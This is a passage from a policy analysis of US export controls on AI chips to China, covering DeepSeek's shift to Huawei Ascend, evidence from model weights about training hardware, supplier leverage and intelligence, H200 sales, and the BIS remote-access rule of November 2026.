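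V4 still runs on CUDA, however. Nvidia supported it on Blackwell chips from the day of release, and Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support*, reports 3,500 tokens (pieces of words) a second for the larger version. That figure is of little use for comparing Nvidia with Huawei without an Ascend test at the same precision, number of users and delay per user.

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six software projects, including its own kernels for attention and for communication between experts. The release also covered TileLang, a language from a separate group for writing kernels at a higher level than Ascend C. Because DeepSeek published the code, smaller companies can reuse work that few could have afforded to do themselves. Shan and Patel see the release as a trade in which Huawei gets a leading laboratory to prove its chips and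 DeepSeek gets computing power it cannot buy elsewhere. They say Huawei's software is already mature, and they expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027.

As a next step, DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*.

### What Chinese laboratories have trained on

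Companies often do not say which chips they used to train their models. Ríos and colleagues searched the documentation of about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They found no sign of the training hardware for at least 40% of the models, and signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581. Among notable laboratories, only Zhipu had documented training on Ascend. The Nvidia count may be too high, because the search treated any use of CUDA as strong evidence of training on Nvidia hardware, and developers often publish CUDA code just for running a model.

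In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) made an early attempt to get round this secrecy by inferring hardware from training code that the Chinese company Tencent had published. Tencent's scripts for its Hunyuan-Large model used NCCL, which pointed to Nvidia. They also used a number format that Nvidia has supported only in chips from 2020 onwards, and a direct chip-to-chip link that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. Tencent had publicly said that it used H20s, which the United States allowed Nvidia to sell to China at the time.

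The paper concluded that better software made limits on hardware futile. Its evidence predates the later rules on memory and the H20, and shows only that Tencent got good results from a weaker Nvidia chip using CUDA-compatible tools. Tencent had worked around a performance limit without reducing its dependence on Nvidia.

Reports conflict on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that it used a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips. A senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips and would probably remove technical signs of their use, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

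On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the research group Unemployment Labs, published evidence from DeepSeek's model files about which chips were used to train the models. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* explains the method. Before training, software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. PyTorch divides this job among parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on the chip. In DePue's simplified example, the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Some weights barely change in training, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training text, so the original pattern can survive.

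DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout. He found patterns matching Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, while earlier models from the same four companies matched Nvidia's older Hopper generation. When he repeated the process on real chips, a Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights, and an older H100 reproduced none. He also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips*.

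The match between chip and starting values is therefore strong, at least for V4-Flash. For the other five models, DePue could not rule out AMD chips set up in an unusual way, though he thinks this unlikely. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, although DePue says unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results.

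The match is less conclusive about training, because a company could create a model's starting values on one chip and train it on another. According to the report, quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), the pattern "supports, without proving" training on Blackwell. The weights also do not show where the chips were. Chinese companies could rent Blackwells in countries such as Malaysia, apparently legally, before the rule of November 2026.

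DePue estimates that training V4-Flash would have taken 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips for six to eight weeks, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500 chips. The chips in his central estimate would have three to four and a half times the nominal computing power of the Ascend cluster in Shenzhen, even though V4-Flash is much smaller than the model that Huawei's team refined there.

Soha reports that the latest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun have Hopper patterns. The food-delivery company Meituan, however, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips. DePue found no pattern in DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have used different hardware or software, or deliberately removed the pattern.

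### Would the lock-in have lasted?

These findings suggest that leading Chinese laboratories still prefer Nvidia for training, but they do not show whether CUDA is the reason. Blackwell chips are several times faster than Huawei's, so a laboratory not tied to CUDA might make the same choice.

People who think lock-in would have kept China dependent can point to DeepSeek's work with Nvidia. Nvidia helped DeepSeek fit its R1 model to the H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market, according to a letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, reported in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). With that support, DeepSeek had little reason to spend engineers' time on Ascend kernels. Shan and Patel say DeepSeek is working with Huawei because it cannot buy the computing power it needs, which also suggests that scarcity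 drove the move. On this view, the controls pushed China's best kernel programmers into improving CANN for everyone else.

Others argue that AI coding tools and open frameworks were already making CUDA easier to leave, though the evidence for coding tools is mixed. *CANNBot-CAKE* reports that AI models asked to write a kernel in one attempt succeed at most 2.1% of the time in Huawei's Ascend C, compared with 44.2–52.6% in CUDA. The models learned from plentiful public CUDA code and very little Ascend C, so at first these tools strengthened Nvidia's position. Huawei has responded with an AI agent that can consult Ascend documentation, run its kernel, read the errors and try again. One earlier tool of this kind reportedly managed 90–100% of simple operations but only 56% of fused ones, which combine several steps, in a private sample of 54. AI can therefore do much of the routine porting, but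 complicated kernels still need experts.

American laboratories can buy all the Nvidia chips they can afford, yet they also run their models on other companies' chips, as Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Huang. Large laboratories can evidently leave CUDA, at least in part, when another chip is good enough and cheap enough. China's largest companies would probably have done the same once Huawei had such a chip, with or without a ban. Smaller developers, who cannot write their own kernels and had little reason to test someone else's, would have been more dependent on CUDA if there had been no ban.

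Chinese policy would also have weakened the lock-in, even without the controls. Ríos and colleagues cite a 2025 report that the authorities had urged DeepSeek to train on Huawei hardware. This pressure might have continued even if Nvidia's best chips had been available. Without the controls, the lock-in would probably have lasted some years longer, but it is hard to believe it would have been permanent. If DeepSeek does train V5 on Ascend, it will have shown that a first-rate laboratory can do its hardest task, training, without CUDA. Whether ordinary Chinese companies can follow will depend on how much of that work DeepSeek and Huawei publish.

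## What a supplier gains from a rival's dependence

If Chinese developers had stayed on CUDA, Nvidia would have earned money from them, and the US government might have gained information and leverage. A supplier sees what its customers order and what goes wrong with it, and an intelligence agency may be able to spy through the equipment itself. Leverage is the power to threaten a cut-off. In theories of weaponized interdependence, both come from the same dominant position, but a threat works only if the customer knows about it, while spying works best when the customer suspects nothing.

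### Rockets, cipher machines and routers

Americans got a close look at Chinese rockets in the 1990s because American satellites were flying on them. The Reagan administration had promised Congress an agreement to protect American technology at the launches. The United States and China signed one in December 1988 and replaced it in February 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service. Clinton administration officials said Defense Department monitors attended both the pre-launch meetings and the launches. The monitors' job was to stop leaks, but it also put them near rockets that used the same boosters as China's CSS-3 and CSS-4 intercontinental missiles.

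Lewis, writing for CEPA, says that dozens of American experts inspected and monitored the rockets and launches, and that the United States gained intelligence from this. He gives no examples, so it is hard to say how much. The access ended when Congress tightened the law and the launches stopped. Chinese engineers also had opportunities to learn from the Americans. When Loral's review committee met 22 Chinese participants in Beijing in 1996, no US monitor was present, and the hotel rooms were probably not safe from Chinese listening devices.

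The evidence is much better for Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, citing an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 for $5.75 million and then rigged its machines so that American codebreakers could read the messages. Later in 2020 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company. According to the CIA history, at times in the 1980s about 40% of the foreign government messages that the National Security Agency (NSA) decoded came from Crypto's machines.

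The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines because they suspected the company's Western ties. American analysts could read the messages of allies and smaller adversaries that used the machines, but they learned about the Soviet Union and China only indirectly, from the messages of countries that dealt with them. The case therefore provides little evidence of how much a supplier can learn from a rival that is already suspicious.

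A 2010 NSA report, leaked by Edward Snowden and published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014, describes a cruder method. NSA staff intercepted routers and servers on their way to foreign customers, installed surveillance implants, resealed the boxes and sent them on. Photographs showed staff opening a box from Cisco, an American network equipment company. Cisco denied helping any government to weaken its products. The method depends on customers buying American equipment, but the manufacturer doesn't have to know about the tampering.

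Other leaked documents show that the NSA could spy on a rival without relying on sales of American technology. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported on Shotgiant, an operation in which the agency broke into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. It wanted to find out whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese military. It also wanted to learn how to exploit Huawei's equipment, because many of its surveillance targets used networks built with it. If China stopped buying American technology, Washington would lose some information but could still gather intelligence by hacking.

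### Sales records and cloud accounts

Ordinary business records are less dramatic, but a government may learn more from them about a rival's AI industry, and a licensing system collects some of them automatically. According to *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released data showing that the Trump administration had approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Officials learn from the applications who wants chips and how many. They receive no such applications when a Chinese company buys Ascend chips at home.

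Suppliers also keep technical records. Moolenaar's letter describing Nvidia's work with DeepSeek relied on documents his committee had obtained from Nvidia. Congress learned from them how a Chinese laboratory had adapted its model to a restricted chip, and it could hardly have learned the same about a model developed on Huawei's hardware.

Sales figures can mislead, however, because chips may be used outside the country where the buyer is billed. In Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, but shipments there accounted for less than 2%.

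Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for suspected smuggling, shows how little a supplier may know even about a large customer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the research group C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to the company, which denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2026 that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its chips. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that, under questioning on 1 December, he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped. The committee's Republican majority wrote that summary and had an interest in making him look evasive, but nobody in Washington seems to have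 had a reliable count.

Nvidia now plans to collect better information by requiring non-US "neoclouds", the smaller companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. It announced the requirement on 30 November, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software can record where individual chips are, but Nvidia does not automatically receive the location data from every customer that uses it.

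Companies that rent out computing power or sell access to AI models can learn more about their customers than chip sellers can. They know how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and who pays, and they can sometimes see the work itself. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had identified and closed accounts used by hackers linked to four governments, including China's. One Chinese group had used OpenAI's models to debug code and write what were probably phishing messages, while another had translated technical papers and looked up information about intelligence agencies. Microsoft and OpenAI would not have seen this activity if the groups had used a Chinese model on Chinese chips.

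Sales contacts can also expose the supplier to a rival's intelligence services. US officials say a Chinese executive who had a relationship with Nvidia's Huang had been in contact with a Chinese spy agency, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Huang told Congress he did not believe the relationship had compromised national security.

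### Threatening a cut-off

ZTE is the clearest case of the United States winning concessions by cutting off supply. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE because it had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE said it had stopped its main operations. It got its suppliers back by paying a $1 billion fine, putting another $400 million in escrow, replacing its board and accepting a compliance team chosen by the US government.

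Washington never offered Huawei comparable terms. After it put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, it issued a series of temporary licences, partly because rural American phone companies relied on Huawei's equipment. That June, during a truce in the trade war, President Trump said American companies could keep selling to Huawei. The foreign direct product rule of 2020 then cut Huawei off from TSMC. This did Huawei great damage. It also influenced the British government's decision in July 2020 to ban new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment and order phone companies to remove what they had by 2027. British security officials had concluded that Huawei would have to replace familiar components with ones they could not vouch for.

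But as far as the public record shows, the cut-off did not make Huawei or Beijing change any policy that Washington objected to. It also used up most of Washington's leverage. Washington could still revoke licences for lesser parts, and in 2024 it revoked some that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell to Huawei, but by then Huawei had a Chinese supplier for its phone processors. ZTE gave in because it could get its old suppliers back, and Huawei had little reason to expect that.

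China used the same kind of power against the United States in 2025. China refines about 91% of the rare earths used in magnets and makes 94% of the strongest permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. These magnets go into cars, wind turbines and weapons. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets made with them. In May a magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago car factory for a week. Washington retaliated by restricting exports of chip design software and other goods to China, then lifted those restrictions in early July as part of a deal to restore magnet supplies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the resumption of H20 chip sales to China to the magnet deal.

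Beijing went further on 9 October, announcing that foreign companies would need its permission to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, even if no part of the sale took place in China. This closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. At the end of the month, Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended the October rules, and Washington suspended a new rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a firm on the list.

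The threat won concessions within months because Beijing could restore supplies as easily as it had stopped them. It also prompted the United States to invest in its own supply, as critics of chip controls expect China to do. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But a target can remain vulnerable for years after it starts work on a substitute. After a Chinese cut-off in 2010, Japan took more than a decade to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to about 60%.

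### Beijing's questions about the H20

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, soon after the company's H20 sales to China were cleared to resume. It asked Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors", hidden functions that would let outsiders access the chip or shut it down. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and claimed that American experts had said the technology was ready.

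Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or remote off-switches, and that adding them would help hackers. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 had either. It is hard for an outside buyer to check, because an AI chip runs low-level software that only its maker fully understands.

Chinese suspicion had some basis, however. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act that May, and supporters of location checks on chips had discussed building them into the hardware. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were separate devices, not functions of the chips, but a Chinese official might reasonably see little difference. In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

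American officials had also said openly that they wanted Chinese customers to become dependent, which makes such a policy harder to carry out. Lutnick said in July that the plan was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting, and that regulators then moved to discourage purchases. Amodei later rejected the premise, writing that "we cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips", The Korea Times reports. The newspaper also quotes the investor Louis-Vincent Gave, who likened Nvidia's approach to that of a drug dealer, who gains power once the customer is hooked.

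### The H200 as a test of managed dependence

After Trump opened the way for H200 sales in December 2025, Washington approved 10 Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Outlook India reports that the chips had to pass through the United States on the way from Taiwan to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains this route.

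Beijing then refused the chips. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn 2026), a commentary newsletter, reports that Chinese customs agents were told in January to block them. It adds that the two governments' conditions conflicted, because Washington required the chips to stay in China while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their overseas operations. In April, Lutnick said Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China.

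Beijing relented slightly in the summer. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report in The Information that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that Washington had licensed more buyers by mid-July but deliveries were still negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* notes that many went to Hong Kong,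 which lacked the electricity to run them.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned five days earlier over reports about his personal relationships. The board reinstated him 11 days after he left.

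| What the figure measures | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US approvals for Chinese companies, December 2025 to May 2026 | nearly 900,000, including AMD's | Licensing data released by a House committee |
| Total imports that Beijing might approve, as of July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 | Press report |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | Two unnamed people |
| H200s that several large internet companies had each received | about 10,000 | One unnamed person |

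The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $25,000 each, that many chips would cost $15 billion, while $2.4 billion would pay for only 96,000. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned most of the stockpile and not booked the sales, or the sources may have overestimated its size. The $2.4 billion fits better with the smaller deliveries, since ten companies with 10,000 chips each would have 100,000.

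If the stockpile was close to 600,000 chips, Beijing was giving up a great deal. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 on Epoch's measure, so that many chips in Hong Kong would have had roughly as much computing power as all the Ascends SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei made in 2025. Chinese companies clearly wanted them. CNA reports that by the end of October a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

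Washington gained little. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion would raise $600 million if charged on the full price, and the licence applications provided some information about Chinese demand. But Washington had little leverage from threatening another ban, because Beijing was already limiting its companies' dependence by keeping most of the chips out. Nvidia's halt then gave those companies another reason to doubt American supply, this time because of the seller's decision.

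This test, like the H20's return in 2025, came late, when Chinese companies already had reason to expect another ban. It still shows how difficult it is to restore dependence after a cut-off, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to threaten to stop chip sales more than once.

### Suspicion and need

American suppliers have lost some Chinese customers because of US spying. Reuters reported in February 2015 that Cisco had 60 products on the Chinese central government's approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. Over the same period the list grew by more than 2,000 products, almost all of them Chinese. This followed Snowden's revelations, which gave officials who wanted to favour Chinese companies a security reason to do so as well. Rules that require tracking could also drive customers away. Nvidia opposes the location and reporting requirements in the proposed Chip Security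 Act, though it also has commercial reasons to dislike them.

Customers do not always leave a supplier they suspect of spying. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months. He had known nothing of the CIA's role, but his public complaints afterwards led Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia to cancel or suspend their contracts. Iran resumed buying almost immediately, according to the CIA history.

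Beijing's behaviour can look similar, since it accused Nvidia of hiding backdoors in one chip and a year later let companies import a more powerful one. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to CNA. Beijing could still block the deliveries, but the companies would hardly have placed the orders if Chinese chips were good enough and plentiful enough.

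Beijing kept the H200 out almost entirely for about seven months while demand for computing power was surging, and afterwards probably let in no more than a small fraction of what Washington had licensed. So it was able to refuse the chips, and it accepted most of the large loss of computing power that refusal entailed. Its warnings about backdoors may have been partly a pretext for protecting Chinese chipmakers, since the policy of self-reliance is older than Snowden's leaks. Security fears probably made the policy easier to enforce on reluctant companies.

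Beijing's rationing also changes what a future cut-off could do. By reserving American chips mainly for training and moving inference to Chinese ones, Beijing is trying to limit its dependence to the task where domestic chips are weakest. Another ban would then slow work on new models, but Chinese companies would keep running existing ones.

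## Chinese AI hardware and models in third countries

Beijing reduces Washington's leverage inside China by rationing American chips. Washington could also lose leverage in other countries, because a government that builds its data centres on Chinese chips needs American ones less. US officials want to keep China from dominating AI data centres as it came to dominate telecommunications, according to *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. So far Chinese companies have done much better abroad with network equipment and AI models than with AI chips.

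### Huawei's networks

Huawei was already the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2019. Its network business therefore shows whether a company under controls can keep its foreign customers, but it can't show that denying a company technology makes it an exporter.

Huawei's losses came mainly where governments banned it. Australia banned it from 5G in August 2018, before the Entity List decision. Britain and Sweden followed in 2020, and Canada in 2022. India never announced a ban but left Huawei out of its 5G trials in 2021. German phone companies agreed only in July 2024 to remove Chinese parts from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and to replace the Chinese software that manages their radio equipment by the end of 2029. By the European Commission's count, only ten of the EU's 27 members had restricted or excluded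 Chinese suppliers by June 2023.

Huawei kept its position in most other places. Brazil let phone companies use Huawei equipment after the 2021 5G auction, and operators in the Gulf and much of Africa kept buying it. The research firm Dell'Oro estimated that Huawei's share of the telecoms equipment market outside China fell by about two percentage points in 2020, to about 20%. Revenue from Huawei's carrier business, which sells to phone companies, fell by 4% between 2019 and 2022, from 297 billion yuan to 284 billion, while the company's total revenue fell by 25%. The carrier figure includes China, where a huge 5G building programme probably offset some of the foreign losses.

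Customers stayed with Huawei partly because its equipment was cheap and Chinese state banks would lend them the money to buy it. The Wall Street Journal estimated in 2019 that Huawei had received as much as $75 billion in state support, including about $46 billion in loans and credit lines from state lenders. Huawei rejected the estimate. Customers also stayed because the first 5G networks ran on top of 4G ones, so an operator that changed its 5G supplier often had to replace working 4G equipment as well. The consultancy Strand Consult estimated in 2022 that Chinese suppliers had provided 59% of Germany's 5G radio equipment, slightly more than their 57% share of its 4G equipment. When Britain imposed its ban, ministers expected the restrictions on Huawei to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

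The bans seem to have hurt Huawei's network business more than the chip controls did. Huawei had stockpiled chips for its base stations before TSMC stopped supplying it, and base stations need far fewer advanced chips than phones or AI data centres. In AI, Huawei is at a disadvantage because most of the world's data centres already run on Nvidia's chips and software.

### Ascend chips: offers and deliveries

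Huawei's attempts to sell Ascend chips abroad have produced more announcements than sales. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, said a project there would install 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. That July Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered small numbers of its older 910B chips to customers in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Thailand, but that no sales had followed.

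| Country | Date of report | Chips | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | May 2025 | 3,000 Ascends | Minister's office withdrew the announcement |
| Gulf states and Thailand | July 2025 | Low thousands of 910Bs | Offers, but no known sales |
| Egypt | August 2026 | 2,008, mostly Ascend 950s | Bid submitted; US preparing a rival bid |
| Malaysia | September 2026 | 910Cs, number unknown | Under evaluation |

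Huawei's bid in Egypt is the best documented case. Egypt had invited bids for data centres for military and surveillance use, according to *중화웨이, 이집트에 최첨단 AI 칩 2천개 공급 제안* (최), a Korean summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Huawei offered 1,408 Ascend 950s for training and 600 chips, either 950s or 910Bs, for inference, and promised to finish within 12 months. Huawei and its partner iFlytek, a Chinese company under US sanctions, proposed systems that would use Egypt's population database to recognise people and vehicles. The State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, which is also reported in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026).

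Malaysia is considering Huawei's Ascend 910C for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) government AI project meant to give the country more control over its own data. As of 8 September, Malaysia had not announced a supplier, according to Wang (2026), *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*. If it chose Huawei, it would be the first foreign government known to have officially picked Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to The Business Times. The purchase would also carry a legal risk, because BIS argues that Ascend chips were probably made with American technology without the required licence and that anyone using them may therefore be breaking US law.

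The Egyptian and Malaysian projects are small. An Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100 on Epoch's measure, so Egypt would get the equivalent of roughly 1,000 H100s. If Malaysia spent its whole budget on chips at an assumed $20,000 each, it would get about 25,000, or about 4% of the 600,000 finished 910Cs reportedly due in 2026. Huawei could supply both countries if it or Beijing decided that the prestige was worth it. Bloomberg reports that Huawei leads a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology.

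Huawei cannot supply foreign customers on the scale that Nvidia does, because it is already short of chips for China. DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia alone would take 80 times as many Ascend chips as the Egyptian bid. Each chip Huawei exports leaves one fewer for Chinese companies, and Huawei has been able to raise its prices at home.

### Chinese models abroad

There is no such shortage of models, since anyone can copy an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its weights) almost for free. A 2025 study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere found that Chinese developers' models accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, against just under 16% for American ones. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, reported in December 2025 that Chinese open models had grown from about 1%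 of its traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

Both figures measure use only roughly. Automated systems download the same model repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch models, and its data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. In a January 2026 report, Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, though Microsoft sells competing services.

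Governments have been wary of DeepSeek's app because it sends data to China. Italy blocked it in early 2025, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from official devices. An open-weight model can avoid that problem because users can run it on their own computers. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a state programme, released a version of its model for Southeast Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen. The previous generation was built on American models from Google and Meta.

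Countries can adopt Qwen or DeepSeek's models without buying Huawei's chips, because both run well on Nvidia's. Chinese models may even increase demand for American hardware, since a free model leaves customers more money for computing. This could change if Chinese laboratories began to design their models mainly for Huawei's Ascend chips, as Huang fears. For now, the popularity of a Chinese model is poor evidence that the whole Chinese technology stack is spreading.

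### Did the controls make China's AI more open?

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, suggest that the controls helped create this flow of free models. They argue that when foreign chips and services become less reliable, software that developers can run and modify themselves becomes more valuable. To test this, they examined GitHub, the main site for sharing code, around the time of the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

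The study counted forks, which developers make when they copy a project into their own account. It compared projects related to large language models with other projects, and Chinese developers with American ones, over the five weeks before and after each event. Across the four events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese group, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 in the American group. The gap was widest around the rules that restricted access to computing power.

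The study's main weakness is how it identified Chinese users. It assigned every fork made up to and including hour 17 to China and every later one to the United States. If the hours are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the 18 hours assigned to China include the working day in Europe, India and Africa, and the morning in New York. Some of the increase may therefore have come from third countries or from Americans.

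Other events could explain part of the increase. If the weeks were counted back from each event, the baseline for the October 2022 rule was mostly China's National Day holiday, when fewer people were at work. The window after the December 2024 rule includes Christmas and the release of DeepSeek's V3, a new model that developers everywhere could copy. Comparing language-model projects with other projects should remove most of the holiday effect, but not the effect of V3's release.

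Jin and colleagues describe a pattern consistent with their argument but do not claim to prove that the controls caused it. Beijing was already promoting open-source software before October 2022, most prominently in its 2021 five-year plan. The controls may have made this existing policy more attractive, particularly to companies that could not run their models for users worldwide.

The study's evidence on use is limited to China and the United States. Developers in both countries copied DeepSeek-R1 at similar rates just after its release, but copying levelled off sooner among Americans. Researchers in the two countries mentioned Chinese models in their papers about equally often. American patents hardly mention Chinese models, and Jin and colleagues suspect that companies' lawyers prefer to leave them out. Publication delay may be part of the reason, because the US patent office usually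 publishes applications 18 months after filing and DeepSeek became famous only in January 2025.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

While Chinese models spread abroad, Chinese companies were renting American chips there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out to restrict this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it released on 16 November and which took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force, but BIS may revise it after public comments close on 19 January 2027.

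Under the rule's first part, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total. An H100 or H200 is rated at 15,832 TPP, so 758 of them would exceed the limit, as would 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to The National Law Review. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much.

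The limit is low for training a leading model. It allows at most 333 B200s, which would take roughly 18 to 36 weeks, instead of six to eight, to do the training that DePue estimates for DeepSeek's V4-Flash. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between data centres that share work over a network, because BIS adds up their capacity. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. It could also rent chips inside the United States, because those have never been exported.

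The ownership test covers any company headquartered in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran, wherever the company is registered. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, such as a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary. Data centres must also check whether Chinese owners control a customer indirectly, so that companies cannot avoid the rule through a spin-off. The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). If a data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

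BIS will decide applications case by case. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for recommendation systems, such as those that rank videos or products, if the supplier reports it to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify.

BIS also claims that part of this was already illegal. It says its October 2023 rule required a licence whenever a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it asks violators to report themselves. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this conflicts with BIS's earlier advice that providing computing power was not an export. BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress never passed it. A court might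 therefore conclude that BIS lacks some of the powers it has claimed.

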